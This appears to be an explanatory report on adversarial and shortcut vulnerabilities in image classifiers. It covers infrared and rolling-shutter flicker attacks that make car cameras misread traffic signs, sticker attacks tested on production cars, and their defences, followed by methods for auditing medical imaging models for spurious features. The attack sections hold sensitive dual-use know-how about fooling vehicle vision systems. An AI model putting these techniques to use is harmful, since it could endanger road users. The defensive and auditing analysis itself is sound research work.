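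The same condition applies to drug trials, where the reward for a single deception could be much larger. Finlayson and colleagues cite a median revenue of $1.67 billion per cancer drug within four years of approval. A sponsor could not use ransomware to make a drug look effective, and outside experts might notice swapped scans when they examined the images. The experts could miss perturbed scans if they only looked at the pictures. They would be more likely to detect the deception if they measured the tumours themselves or ran the original scanner files through the software again.

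## How invisible signals can deceive vehicle cameras, and what blocks them

An attacker in a hospital may be able to edit an image file before the software reads it. A car's software reads each frame as soon as the camera takes it, so an attacker at the roadside normally has to change the scene by putting something on or near a traffic sign, or shining light on it, and rely on the camera to capture the change.

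### Why pixel-level perturbations rarely work on the road

A pixel-level perturbation sets every pixel of one particular image, which an attacker at the roadside cannot do because the sign covers different pixels in each frame. *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) used a test camera with 1,088 rows of pixels. Given its lens, a sign 75 cm tall would fill about 300 of those rows at 10 metres but only 94 at 32 metres. If an attacker printed a pattern whose smallest dots each filled one pixel at 10 metres, about ten dots would fall on each pixel at 32 metres, and the camera would average them. Much of a pixel-level perturbation would then cancel out, because it usually brightens some dots and darkens their neighbours.

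*Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues, 2025) lists the changes that a pattern on a sign should withstand, including viewing angles of up to 35 degrees either way, lightness changes of up to 20%, a misalignment of five pixels, and motion blur. A perturbation bound of 4/255 limits changes to 1.6% of the brightness scale, which printing errors and sensor noise can easily exceed.

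The camera also alters the picture by automatically adjusting exposure and white balance. Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026), in *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, simulated an attack on a stop sign before trying it on a real one. The attack worked both times, but the classifiers' most common wrong answers differed, largely because reflections and white balance had changed the sign's red.

Attackers can compensate by designing a pattern that works on average over many simulated views, and by making it stronger. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) notes that physical attacks often need larger perturbations for this reason. But a pattern strong enough for the road, such as black-and-white stickers on a sign, is usually strong enough for a driver to see. It may also work on only one model. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*,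 Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested an older pixel-level pattern designed to make recognition models mistake it for a stop sign. In simulated scenes, its success rate was 98.6% on the model used to design it but averaged 17.0% across eight models.

An attacker can use light that the camera records but the driver does not see, so the signal can be strong without the driver noticing it. Infrared light can put a bright magenta patch on the camera's picture of a stop sign, and fast flicker can cover it in coloured stripes, while the driver sees an ordinary sign. Anyone who looked at the recorded frames would notice the change. Because the change exceeds a small perturbation bound such as 4/255, even a model that relies only on robust features could misread the sign.

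### How a camera records what the driver cannot see

People see light up to a wavelength of about 760 nanometres. CMOS sensors, the common type in car cameras, also respond to near-infrared light up to about 1,000 nanometres. The sensor records infrared in its red, green and blue channels, so the light appears red, purple or magenta, depending on the sensor. Ordinary cameras have a filter that blocks infrared. According to Zimmer and colleagues, car makers often omit it to save money and because infrared improves the camera's images in the dark. In *Invisible Reflections* (2024), Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues attacked vehicle cameras without this filter by reflecting an infrared laser off traffic signs.

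The rolling shutter provides another way in. Most CMOS sensors do not expose the whole image at once. They start with the top row and expose each following row slightly later, by 30 microseconds in Guo and colleagues' camera. People cannot see flicker faster than about 50 to 90 cycles a second, so a lamp that flickers faster looks steady. In the image, however, it leaves stripes, because it is bright while some rows are exposing and dim while others are. The lamp's contribution to row v is

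g(v) = (1/T) ∫ f(t) dt, from t = v·r to t = v·r + T,

where f(t) is the lamp's brightness at time t, r is the delay between rows and T is the exposure time. In words, each row records the lamp's average brightness during its own exposure.

By the same formula, the attack should fail when the exposure is too long. A brief flash affects every row that is exposing at that moment, which is about T/r rows. With an exposure of 1/1000 of a second, that is 33 rows, narrow enough to fit several distinct stripes on a sign 20 metres away, which fills about 150 rows. With 1/250 of a second, it is 133 rows, so each stripe smears across most of the sign. Guo and colleagues found this pattern on a 1:10 scale model of a road. With exposures of 1/750 of a second or less, they could impose a chosen wrong answer across the range of distances. At 1/500 they could do so only within the equivalent of 17.5 metres,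 and at 1/250 they failed at every distance.

Kühr and colleagues' infrared attack needs a long exposure instead. They put a small fan-like display in front of the sign, with infrared LEDs on its blades that trace a shape as they spin. The camera records the whole shape only if the exposure lasts at least one full turn. An exposure of 1/500 of a second would require 500 turns a second, so the display does not work in bright daylight, when cameras use short exposures. An exposure short enough for the stripes is therefore too short for the display at any practical speed.

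### Tests on research systems

None of these three teams tested a production car's own recognition software. They mounted cameras in real cars, drove towards a sign, and ran the frames through research models. The main conditions and results were as follows:

| | Rolling-shutter stripes (2024) | Projected infrared pattern (2025) | Rotating infrared display (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Rolling shutter, short exposure | No infrared filter | No infrared filter, long exposure |
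| Light | Partly cloudy daytime | About 1,000 lux | Indoor car park |
| Distance | 32 to 10 m | From 30 m | From 30 m |
| Speed | About 10 km/h, with further runs up to 30 km/h | 10 and 30 km/h | Up to 10 km/h |
| Frames misread | 73–82% on average, with no device on the car | 80–99%, depending on the aim | 23–98%, depending on the model and the run |
| Production recognition system | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

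Guo and colleagues came closest to a real vehicle by using the default main camera in the reference design for Baidu's Apollo self-driving system, but they trained their own classifier on German traffic signs. Randomly placed stripes almost never changed its classification. Stripes without timing control caused errors in 54.5% of frames, but the wrong classifications kept changing, which a car's software could treat as a fault. When the researchers tracked the car and adjusted the flicker to its position, the share of wrong classifications rose to 81.5%, or to 73.4% when they designed the flicker without access to the model's parameters.

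Making the classifier report a particular sign also required a sensor on the camera's power cable. With the sensor, the classifier reported the chosen sign in 83.2% of frames on average and in more than 97% in the best run. The attack was weakest at long range, succeeding in only 46.7% of frames when the sign first came into view, but its success rate stayed above 80% within 25 metres. Speed made no noticeable difference between 10 and 30 km/h.

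These results depend on demanding conditions. Even without the cable sensor, the attacker must know the camera's specifications, have a copy of the recognition model to test against, and track one car at a time. Strong sunlight can also overpower the lamp. Some signs are harder to disguise. In tests with a stationary camera, the version without the cable sensor made the classifier misread the stop sign in 89.8% of frames but the yield sign in only 54.8%, perhaps because the yield sign's inverted triangle is distinctive. When the researchers could not use the model's parameters, the classifier never misread the yield sign.

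Zimmer and colleagues projected an infrared pattern onto the sign from a lamp two metres away. They could see the model's output scores but not its parameters. With a stationary camera 4 to 9 metres from the sign, the attack worked more than 90% of the time in almost all positions. In the moving car, it most reliably turned a speed limit into a lower one, in 99.4% of frames at 10 km/h and 98.0% at 30 km/h. At the same two speeds, it made a stop sign look like a speed limit in 96.3% and 84.5% of frames, and hid a sign completely in 79.8% and 85.7%.

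These figures are limited evidence about daytime driving, because direct sunlight on a sign can exceed 100,000 lux, a hundred times the level in the outdoor tests. In Zimmer and colleagues' simulations, the success rate for making higher speed limits register as the lowest one fell from 92.5% at 2,000 lux to 41.1% at 4,000. An attacker would also need a pattern that works on the car's model. In simulations, patterns designed on a simple classifier fooled more complex ones about 63% of the time.

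Kühr and colleagues tested their display on 12 models, with a stationary camera 5 to 20 metres away. Many of the models read the stop sign correctly at 5 metres but not at 10 metres or more. In driving tests with seven of the models and a speed-limit sign, the results varied widely by model. Over five runs, one model misread between 23% and 60% of frames, and another between 74% and 98%. With the display spinning but its LEDs off, the models read nearly all the images correctly, so the errors came from the infrared light rather than the hardware in front of the sign. When the researchers deliberately misplaced the display on a stop sign, it had almost no effect at 5 metres on the two models they tried.

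### What blocks the signals

An infrared cutoff filter blocked the rotating display. Kühr and colleagues took pictures with the same type of sensor, with and without the filter. Two models misread every image taken without the filter and none taken with it, because the filter kept the display from appearing in the pictures. The filter protects any model and, like the restrictions on the breast cancer program Allix5, works even if nobody knows which features are involved.

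Zimmer and colleagues nevertheless call filters infeasible, because they add cost and impair the camera at night, when infrared helps it to detect lane markings. That seems too sweeping. A manufacturer could filter the camera that reads signs and leave another unfiltered for night driving, though the extra camera would cost money. Neither team measured how much a filter would reduce night vision, the figure that would matter most to a car maker. Zimmer and colleagues also tried covering the signs with infrared-absorbing film, but this made the signs considerably harder to recognise in ordinary light.

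Software defences can help cars that are already on the road, but they were less effective:

| Defence | Tested on | Attacks that still got through |
|---|---|---|
| None | Simulated infrared patterns | 95.2% |
| Smoothing the image | Simulated infrared patterns | 61.8% or 67.7%, depending on the method |
| Adversarial training | Simulated infrared patterns | 62.9% |
| Counting shapes, stationary camera | Real projected patterns | 2.1% |
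| Counting shapes, moving car | Real projected patterns | 25.3% |
| Comparing colour channels | Real rotating display | 1–45%, depending on the setting |

Zimmer and colleagues' patterns break a sign into many more pieces than its normal design contains, so their shape count rejects any sign with more pieces than a set threshold. The best threshold was 22 for the stationary camera and 9 for the moving car, but the researchers found both values using the same images on which they report the results. A car would have to use a threshold chosen in advance, so the reported results are probably optimistic. An attacker who knew about the check could also try patterns with fewer pieces.

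The colour check looks for a trace of infrared itself. Around the brightest part of the display, Kühr and colleagues' sensor recorded more high values in red and blue than in green. Checking for this imbalance caught between 55% and 99% of attacked images and raised only two false alarms in about 27,000 normal ones. The low false-alarm rate makes the check attractive as a warning, even though it misses many attacks. The imbalance depends on the sensor, so each manufacturer would have to determine it for its own camera.

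A check can also be too specific to one light source. Sato and colleagues detected 96% of their laser attacks from the physical properties of the reflections, but Zimmer and colleagues point out that this method relies on the speckle typical of laser light, which their lamp does not produce strongly. Watching for answers that change from frame to frame may not help much either, because in one of the Zimmer team's drives the model gave the same wrong answer in all but one of 163 frames.

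The rolling-shutter stripes come from visible light, so an infrared filter would not stop them. A global shutter would prevent them because it exposes all rows at once. Guo and colleagues also suggest exposing the rows in random order, adding a second camera with different specifications, or checking signs against a map. They did not measure how well any of these would work. Judging by their exposure tests, a longer exposure would probably also work, but it would blur moving scenes.

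### Tests on four production cars

The best evidence about cars that people can buy comes from visible patches, not invisible light. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, tested four recent car models from leading US brands. The researchers recreated three published attacks that use stickers to hide a sign from the software. They designed each attack on two public vision models, then tried it on each car with a stop sign, a 25 mph limit sign or both, depending on which the car could recognise. This made 30 combinations, each run three times.

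The attacks succeeded in all three runs for two of the 30 combinations and failed in all three for the other 28. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers, which had tested transfer between research models. Both successes involved the stop sign on the same car, which still recognised the speed limit under every attack. One of the three attacks had fooled a commercial car in its original paper but failed on all four cars here.

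The two averages measure slightly different things. The original papers mostly counted the frames in which a model missed the sign, whereas Wang and colleagues checked whether the car displayed the sign to the driver when it should. They also drove at only 5 mph for safety, so the car took about 22 seconds to cover the 50 metres to the sign, compared with less than 4 seconds at 30 mph. The attacks might work better at normal speeds, because the software would have far less time to recognise the sign.

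Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This is probably too high, since it counts all sales by five brands, and they tested only one model from each of four. The study shows that attacks that succeed on research models may fail on a production car, but it did not test invisible attacks, so it cannot show how such a car would respond to infrared light or flicker.

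### Why hiding a sign is harder than faking one

One likely reason for the failures is that many cars store a sign once they have detected it. Wang and colleagues showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past where it had been. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. They cleared a stop sign from the display, or began to show a speed limit, only when they passed that point. Ordinary object tracking keeps a detection for about three seconds at most.

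To hide a sign from such a car, an attack must succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. To create a false sign, it needs to succeed only once. If an attack works with probability x at each of m independent moments, then

chance of hiding a sign = xᵐ

chance of creating a false sign = 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ.

An attack that must hide a sign at all 20 moments, and has a 90% chance of doing so at each one, succeeds with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. An attack that creates a false sign has to work only once, so even a 10% chance at each moment gives it about an 88% chance of success overall.

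Wang and colleagues use the same formulas with two to five moments. They reason that a car can store a sign within one second and that a sign normally stays in view for at least two to five seconds. The difference is then much smaller:

| Detection moments | Hiding, 90% success at each | False sign, 10% success at each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% |
| 2 | 81% | 19% |
| 5 | 59% | 41% |
| 20 | 12% | 88% |

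Twenty moments is a plausible number if the car can store a sign in about 0.11 seconds, since it covers 30 metres at 30 mph in about 2.2 seconds. The shortest display that Wang and colleagues tried was one second, so the true storage time could be well below that. When they applied their model to published attacks, they averaged over storage times from 0.05 to 1 second.

The assumption of independence is less realistic, because consecutive frames look alike and an attack that works in one will probably work in the next. In the extreme case, the attack succeeds or fails in all frames together, so the 20 moments count as one and the chances return to 90% and 10%. Real attacks should fall between the first and last rows of the table.

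Success also varies with distance, and one weak stretch can ruin an attempt to hide a sign. One of the sticker attacks hid a stop sign from a research model in every frame at 25 to 30 metres but in only 10.0% of frames at 5 to 10 metres, with an average of 56.8% over all distances. After allowing for memory, Wang and colleagues estimated that it would hide the sign from a car only 6.6% of the time. However, memory probably does not fully explain the failures on production cars, because all six attacks on the car that showed no memory also failed.

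Tests by Ma and colleagues support the idea that false signs are easier. They used an image generator to make pictures that resemble street art or advertisements but that recognition software misidentifies as signs. Two production cars displayed a false 5 km/h limit or "children crossing" sign in 97% of runs, with ten runs for each position and sign. These results can't be compared directly with those of the sticker attacks, because the method was newer and the cars may have been different models. The pictures were visible, but only 21% of survey respondents took them for real signs. The researchers checked what the cars displayed, not whether they braked. In a driving simulator, a false stop sign made with the same method caused an unnecessary stop in all ten runs.

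Among the invisible attacks, a car's memory of signs it has already detected matters most for those that try to hide a sign. Zimmer and colleagues hid signs in 85.7% of frames at 30 km/h, a speed at which a car covers the last 30 metres in 3.6 seconds. If the car needs a full second to store a sign, the formula gives a 57% chance (0.857^3.6) of hiding the sign for the whole approach. With 20 detection moments, the chance falls to about 5% (0.857^20).

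When an attack makes a car mistake one sign for another, the outcome depends on which reading the car keeps. Wang and colleagues point out that a car might keep its first reading or replace it with a later one, but they did not test this. Guo and colleagues' stripes worked better at close range, so they would be more dangerous to a car that updates its reading. Kühr and colleagues' display often worked better from farther away, which would make it more effective against a car that keeps its first reading.

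## How to test whether a model relies on imperceptible features

A vehicle maker can block infrared light with a lens filter even if it doesn't know whether its model uses that light. A hospital cannot filter out a trace left by a scanner, or a texture, that nobody has described, so it first needs to find out whether its model relies on one.

A sensible audit starts with tests that need only images and records, then compares the model's outputs, and ends with tests that need the model's internal values or new training. A hospital can run most of the early tests on a closed product, where it can see only the result for each image it submits.

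| Test, in order | What the tester needs | Possible on a closed product? |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset audit | Labelled images and records of how staff took them | Yes, on the hospital's own images |
| Unlinked test set | Labelled images from several sources | Yes |
| Removing detail or regions | Edited copies of the images | Yes, if the product accepts them |
| Small perturbations | The model's parameters, for the strongest version | Only simple versions |
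| Counterfactual images | An image generator and specialists | Only some versions |
| Reading internal values | The values in the model's inner layers | No |
| Shortcut testing | The training data and the means to retrain | No |
| Sparse features | The values in the model's inner layers | No |

### Ranking the possible shortcuts

The auditor begins by listing everything on record about each image besides the diagnosis, such as the scanner, the year and the patient's age. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, rank such attributes by shortcut risk with a method called G-AUDIT, which develops the approach of *Data AUDIT* (2023). Each attribute A gets two scores. Its utility is the amount it reveals about the diagnosis Y:

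utility = H(Y) − H(Y | A).

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the diagnosis, measured as entropy, and H(Y | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known. G-AUDIT also corrects this score for chance and for the number of categories.

Detectability measures how well a network can recover the attribute from the image alone. The auditor trains a network to predict the attribute, then measures how much information its predictions on held-out images give about the true values. If the disease alters the image, the auditor trains a separate network for each diagnosis, so that no network can use signs of the disease to predict the attribute.

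An attribute with high scores on both counts is a likely shortcut. Drenkow and colleagues applied the method to a public collection of 25,331 images of skin lesions, labelled malignant or benign:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
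| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

Few auditors would suspect an image's original height. The network had no direct access to it either, because the researchers had resized every picture to the same dimensions. The original dimensions probably correlate with the camera or the clinic, which leave other traces in the image. Skin colour was fairly easy to detect but did not help predict the diagnosis in this collection, so using it as a shortcut would have done little to improve a model's accuracy.

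To estimate how much harm this could cause, the team added an artificial mark to the images, varied how strongly it correlated with the diagnosis, and trained a classifier at each strength. They then tested the classifiers on images where the mark indicated the wrong diagnosis. When the mark was about as informative as the real attributes, the AUC fell by roughly 0.2. This is a worst case, because the mark was fully detectable and its correlation with the diagnosis was completely reversed.

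A high rank is only a reason to test further. Age, for example, can rank high because it affects the risk of disease, so a doctor has to judge which attributes are legitimate. The audit also cannot rank attributes that nobody recorded. This matters because the networks that predicted beer drinking from knee X-rays kept finding other patterns after the researchers removed the listed ones. A hospital can audit its own images before it buys a product, but only the developer can audit the training data.

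### Unlinking the hospital from the diagnosis

Ordinary test sets often contain the same shortcuts as the training images, so they overestimate how well a model will generalise (*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, 2026). The auditor can also test the model on images selected so that the disease is equally common at every hospital, or on every scanner, and compare the score with the one from the ordinary test set. The AUC of the hypothetical classifier that recognised only whether an X-ray came from hospital A or B would fall from 0.75 to 0.5.

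*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of test to a classifier for collapsed lungs. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, which is clearly visible on an X-ray. The researchers trained the classifier on 1,152 X-rays in which every patient with a collapsed lung had a drain and nobody else did. They tested it on 100 patients, 25 for each combination of drain and diagnosis. The classifier's accuracy in its worst group was 33.3%, compared with 56.0% for one trained on balanced data. Such a shortcut is dangerous because patients without a drain include those who haven't been treated yet.

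With 25 patients in a group, a single patient changes the group's score by four points, so small differences mean little. The score may also drop for reasons other than reliance on the feature, for instance if one hospital sees harder cases. The test only covers the attributes that the auditor has unlinked, so a set balanced by hospital may still contain more pneumonia among patients X-rayed in bed.

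The auditor should also check results at the product's decision threshold. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) moved a network from its training hospital to Stanford. The network still ranked patients well for fluid in the lungs, with an AUC above 0.82, but the share of cases it flagged fell from 42.4% to 0.8%.

### Removing detail from mammograms

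An auditor may suspect that a model relies on a certain type of image detail without knowing which attribute that detail reflects. Removing the detail and checking how the output changes can show whether the model relies on it. *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis* (Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2022) reports such a test on mammograms. Radiologists were given the same altered images, which makes the experiment a good template for an audit.

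One study applied a low-pass filter to 720 breast-screening exams at nine levels, from no blur to severe blur. It described the eight blurred levels by a wavelength on the breast, from 0.17 to 4 mm. Ten radiologists read all 720 exams and decided whether each breast contained a malignant lesion. Each radiologist saw an exam only once, at a randomly chosen level, because memory of a sharper version could have influenced a second reading. Five networks, trained from different random starting points, read every exam at all nine levels.

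The radiologists had therefore judged only about a ninth of the possible combinations. Makino and colleagues filled the gaps with a statistical model:

P(reader r calls exam n malignant at level s) = σ( b_g + μ_n + γ_{s,g} + ν_{r,g} ).

The function σ converts the sum into a probability. The baseline for lesion type g is b_g, μ_n reflects the individual exam, and ν_{r,g} reflects the habits of the reader (a radiologist or a network). The term γ_{s,g} is the effect of blurring at level s on lesions of type g. A negative value means blurring made readers less likely to call the exam malignant. The researchers also measured how much the readers' answers differed between malignant and non-malignant cases.

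One experiment compared how blurring affected radiologists and networks on two types of lesion. For microcalcifications, which are tiny specks of calcium, blurring made both perform worse, so the experiment could not show that they used different features. For soft tissue lesions, such as masses, blurring had almost no effect on the radiologists, but it made the networks less confident and less able to separate malignant cases from the rest. The networks were relying on high frequencies, meaning fine detail, that the radiologists ignored.

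Much of this ignored detail was visible. Earlier research had found that radiologists notice blur from about 0.4 mm, and the conclusion still holds when the three blur levels below that are excluded. The networks were therefore using something closer to an unrecognised pattern than to a signal humans cannot see.

### Why the lesion types had to be separate

When Makino and colleagues combined the two lesion types, radiologists and networks appeared about equally sensitive to blur. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within groups disappears or reverses when the groups are combined.

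Suppose a hypothetical test has equal numbers of microcalcifications and soft tissue lesions. Blurring lowers the radiologists' detection rate by 30 percentage points for microcalcifications and leaves it unchanged for soft tissue lesions, while the networks lose 15 points on each. Both groups lose 15 points overall, so an auditor who saw only the total would wrongly conclude that radiologists and networks use the same detail.

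Splitting the data further can make the groups too small. The 720 exams contained only 30 cases of malignant soft tissue lesions, so the researchers grouped masses, asymmetries and distortions together. Choosing groups that are medically different but still large enough requires a radiologist's knowledge.

### Where the detail was, and whether the networks needed it

Seven radiologists then marked up to three of the most suspicious regions in each image of 120 exams, and the researchers blurred only the inside or only the outside of these regions. For soft tissue lesions, blurring the outside harmed the networks' performance about as much as blurring the whole image, while blurring the inside harmed it less. Much of the detail the networks used was therefore spread across parts of the breast that the radiologists did not consider suspicious.

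In any test that alters images, a network may perform worse simply because the images differ from those it was trained on. To check this, Makino and colleagues trained new networks on blurred images. For microcalcifications, most of the drop in performance remained, so blurring had removed information that the networks needed. For soft tissue lesions, the new networks separated the cases about as well as networks trained and tested on sharp images, which shows that the original networks had relied on detail they did not need.

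A hospital can blur exported images and submit them to a closed product, but only the developer can run this retraining check. Both can also remove whole regions of an image. *Mask of Truth* (Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues, 2025) did this with 93,203 chest X-rays. For all five conditions studied, networks trained on full images did better when the lungs were blacked out than when only the lungs were visible. Networks trained and tested with a rectangle over the lungs still had an AUC of at least 0.74 for pneumonia, compared with 0.60 for a simple model given only the patient's birth year, sex and X-ray view.

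Removing a region can also mislead, because an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs may show outside the blacked-out area, and the outline of the mask itself contains information. In photographs of the eye, Sourget and colleagues kept only the optic disc, which doctors examine for glaucoma, and slightly enlarged the visible area for one of the two diagnostic groups. This raised the AUC to 1.0. Using a mask of the same size and shape for every patient would reduce this problem.

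### Small perturbations and fair controls

A developer can use the model's parameters to search for the most damaging perturbation within a bound such as 4/255. As a control, they can shuffle the perturbation's pixel values, as Bortsova and colleagues did. If only the unshuffled version greatly lowers the AUC, the model probably relies on non-robust features.

A perturbation may change a network's prediction because of a bug in that particular network, rather than because the network relies on imperceptible features. In that case, the same perturbation will usually fail on freshly trained copies. Training a new network on perturbed, relabelled scans, as Mouton and colleagues did, tests whether the images contain useful non-robust features at all, not whether a given model relies on them.

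Failing to find a small image change that alters a model's output is weak evidence of robustness, because a better search might find one. A hospital without access to the model's parameters can still apply small changes that its own equipment might cause, such as a shift in contrast or colour, and count how many results cross the decision threshold. This test will rarely find the worst case, but any change it finds that alters a result matters in practice.

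### Counterfactual images for physicians to review

Each test so far requires the auditor to choose what to change. A counterfactual image reverses this. It is an edited version of a real image that makes the model change its answer, and the auditor looks for what the editing changed. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, used such images to audit five classifiers for skin cancer, two of them from smartphone apps. The journal version is *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023). Their procedure was as follows:

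1. Train an image generator together with the classifier. From each photograph it makes two similar versions, one that the classifier calls benign and one that it calls malignant.
2. Discard pairs that fail to produce these answers or that contain obvious artefacts.
3. Show the rest in random order to two dermatologists, who work independently and do not know which version is which. They record every difference they notice, in their own words.
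4. Count how often each difference occurs and in which direction it moves the classifier.

Across thousands of images, the most common difference was darker pigment in the lesion, which dermatologists also treat as a warning sign. But the classifiers also responded to hair, the texture of the surrounding skin and a pink tint over the whole picture. For one classifier, the dermatologists noted a pinker background in 42% of pairs.

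DeGrave and colleagues then tested the effect of tint directly by shifting the colour of 20,260 images. Pinker images moved the predictions of one classifier, DeepDerm, towards benign and those of another, Scanoma, towards malignant, as the counterfactuals had suggested. This test is stronger evidence than the counterfactuals because the researchers controlled exactly what changed. A different lamp or camera setting could produce a similar colour shift.

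The method depends on what dermatologists can see and describe, so it may miss patterns specific to a network. The generator can also mix causes together, so darker surrounding skin in the "malignant" versions might reflect skin tone, lighting or both. It also needs the classifier's parameters, which the developers of several other products refused to share.

*RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only a model's scores. A generator follows a text instruction to add a disease to a normal chest X-ray, and the test checks whether the model also raises its scores for diseases the instruction didn't mention. All four existing models tested did. To make the models comparable, *RoentMod* converts each score to a percentile among that model's scores for all patients. In the model that seemed to rely on shortcuts least, adding a lung mass raised the scores for the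 other findings by 20 to 58 percentile points.

Some of these rises may have been correct, because the edited images often showed more than the intended disease. Radiologists saw an enlarged heart in 92% of the images meant to show only fluid in the lungs, and in 35–50% of the images for each other disease. Cooke and colleagues also acknowledge that their edits may contain subtle changes that no reader can see. This is a serious weakness in an audit of imperceptible features, because the model may be reacting to traces of the generator. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, eye specialists could hardly tell counterfactual retinal images from real ones, but a model might still detect differences that they missed.

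### Reading the internal values

A developer can also train probes on the model's inner layers to check whether they encode a given attribute. A successful probe does not show that the model relies on the attribute, so probing works best for choosing which attributes to examine with a more demanding test.

Some methods also raise false alarms. *SHORTKIT-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) assembled 20 methods of detecting shortcuts and tested 12 of them on artificial data, with and without a known trace. Three of the 12 gave a positive result every time, even when there was no trace. Requiring at least seven methods to agree eliminated the false alarms, but only five detected a weak trace, so that rule would miss it. On a public collection of chest X-rays, six to eight of 13 methods detected the patient's sex. Without the three unreliable methods, three to five of the remaining ten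 did.

A probe can also miss information that is present. Fel and colleagues used a technique that removes linearly readable information about an attribute from one layer, and tested it on the background in photographs of birds. A newly trained linear probe then had an AUC of only 0.59, but a nonlinear probe still had an AUC above 0.98. Two layers later, linear probes could detect the background again. An auditor who uses only linear probes on one layer may therefore wrongly report that the model no longer encodes an attribute.

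### Shortcut testing

Brown and colleagues varied how strongly a classifier encodes an attribute, such as the patient's age, by giving the network a second output that predicts the attribute. During training, they multiplied the signal from this output by a chosen factor. A positive factor pushes the network to encode age more strongly, and a negative one less strongly. They trained 125 versions of a classifier for fluid around the lungs, using 25 factors and five random starting points for each.

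For every version of the classifier, they measured how accurately a probe could predict age and how much the classifier's error rates varied with age. If versions that encode age more strongly also have more unequal error rates, the classifier is probably using age as a shortcut. This relationship was weak with the original training data (absolute rank correlation 0.224) and strong after they widened the age gap between ill and healthy patients (0.668). They found no significant relationship when ages were balanced. AUC alone would not have revealed the shortcut, because it was slightly higher with the widened age gap (0.901) than with the original data (0.882).

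The test only works if the versions differ enough. Brown and colleagues used two reference points for age, an average error of 6.4 years from a network trained only to predict age and 13.6 years from always guessing the average age. The versions' errors in predicting age should cover most of that range. Small patient groups can make the measured inequality unreliable, and the test detects a shortcut without measuring how much harm it does. The developer also needs a record of the attribute for each patient. A hospital cannot run this test on a closed product, though it can ask the developer for the results.

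### Naming features with sparse autoencoders

Researchers have recently tried to find shortcuts without specifying candidates in advance. One tool they use is a sparse autoencoder, an additional network that rewrites a model's internal values as a long list of features, only a few of which are active for any one image. Each feature is then more likely to represent a single thing that a person can name.

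Fel and colleagues extracted 12,288 such features from a chest X-ray model and kept the 120 that best separated patients with and without a collapsed lung. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, described each feature and rated how likely it was to be something other than a sign of the disease, without knowing which patients had drains. The 38 features it rated most suspicious included drains, heart monitor wires, printed text and a black strip at the edge of the image. When the researchers trained the classifier to rely less on these features, it did at least as well in its worst group as one trained on balanced data in several tests. That improvement is the evidence that the classifier had relied on these features, which the descriptions alone could not show. *Mammo-SAE* (Nakka, 2025) applied sparse autoencoders to a mammography model and also found confounding factors behind its decisions.

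It is unclear how many features people could name in this way. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) used CT and MRI scans and had an AI system describe the 100 most coherent features from each of two models. A second copy of the system picked the right description out of five for 83 features of one model and 70 of the other, where guessing would give 20. But these were the best 100 of several thousand features, the scans showed only normal anatomy, and no clinician checked the descriptions. Automatic descriptions of imperceptible features are especially likely to be plausible but wrong.

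### Why a saliency map is not enough

Many products display a saliency map, a heatmap of the areas that most influenced the result. A doctor who sees the right area highlighted may assume that the model based its prediction on the right evidence. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* warns of an "illusion of interpretability", because such maps rarely distinguish the cause of a prediction from things that merely accompany it.

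Chapagai and colleagues tested how much the maps reveal about errors, using two networks and chest X-rays from the training hospital, from Stanford and from two hospitals in Hanoi. On the Stanford images, the brightest point on the better network's map fell inside the area that radiologists had outlined for 57.5% of findings. Other radiologists, asked to mark a single point, placed it inside the area 88.8% of the time.

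To test whether a sensible-looking map meant a correct answer, the researchers measured how much each map concentrated on the chest and added this measure to an error detector based on the network's confidence. It could not have improved the detector's AUC by more than about 0.011 at any hospital. For one network, it made the detector worse in Hanoi, where concentrated maps were associated with right answers. At the training hospital, they had been associated slightly more often with wrong ones. In Hanoi, 56.6% of that network's positive results were false. Keeping only the half with the highest confidence lowered this to 42.1%, while keeping only the half with the most concentrated maps lowered it to 50.3%.

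In a common network design, the last step averages the evidence for a disease over all positions in the image. The standard heatmap for such a network shows the same numbers before averaging, so it adds no independent evidence about the score. Heatmaps are also poorly suited to features without a specific location. A pink tint or a scanner's noise pattern covers the whole image, including the lesion, so a heatmap centred on the lesion would look the same whether the network used the lesion's shape or its tint.

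### An invented audit of a chest X-ray product

This example, including its numbers, is invented. A hospital is considering a closed program that flags pneumonia. It has a portable X-ray machine for patients in bed and a fixed one in the radiology department. It collects 1,000 past images from each, with diagnoses its doctors have confirmed.

Pneumonia is present in 30% of images from portable machines and 5% of those from fixed machines. Knowing which type of machine took an image reduces uncertainty about the diagnosis by 13%, from 0.67 to 0.58 bits, more than any other recorded attribute does. The hospital's physicist trained a small network that correctly identifies the machine type in 98% of images. The machine type is therefore the leading candidate for a shortcut the model may be using.

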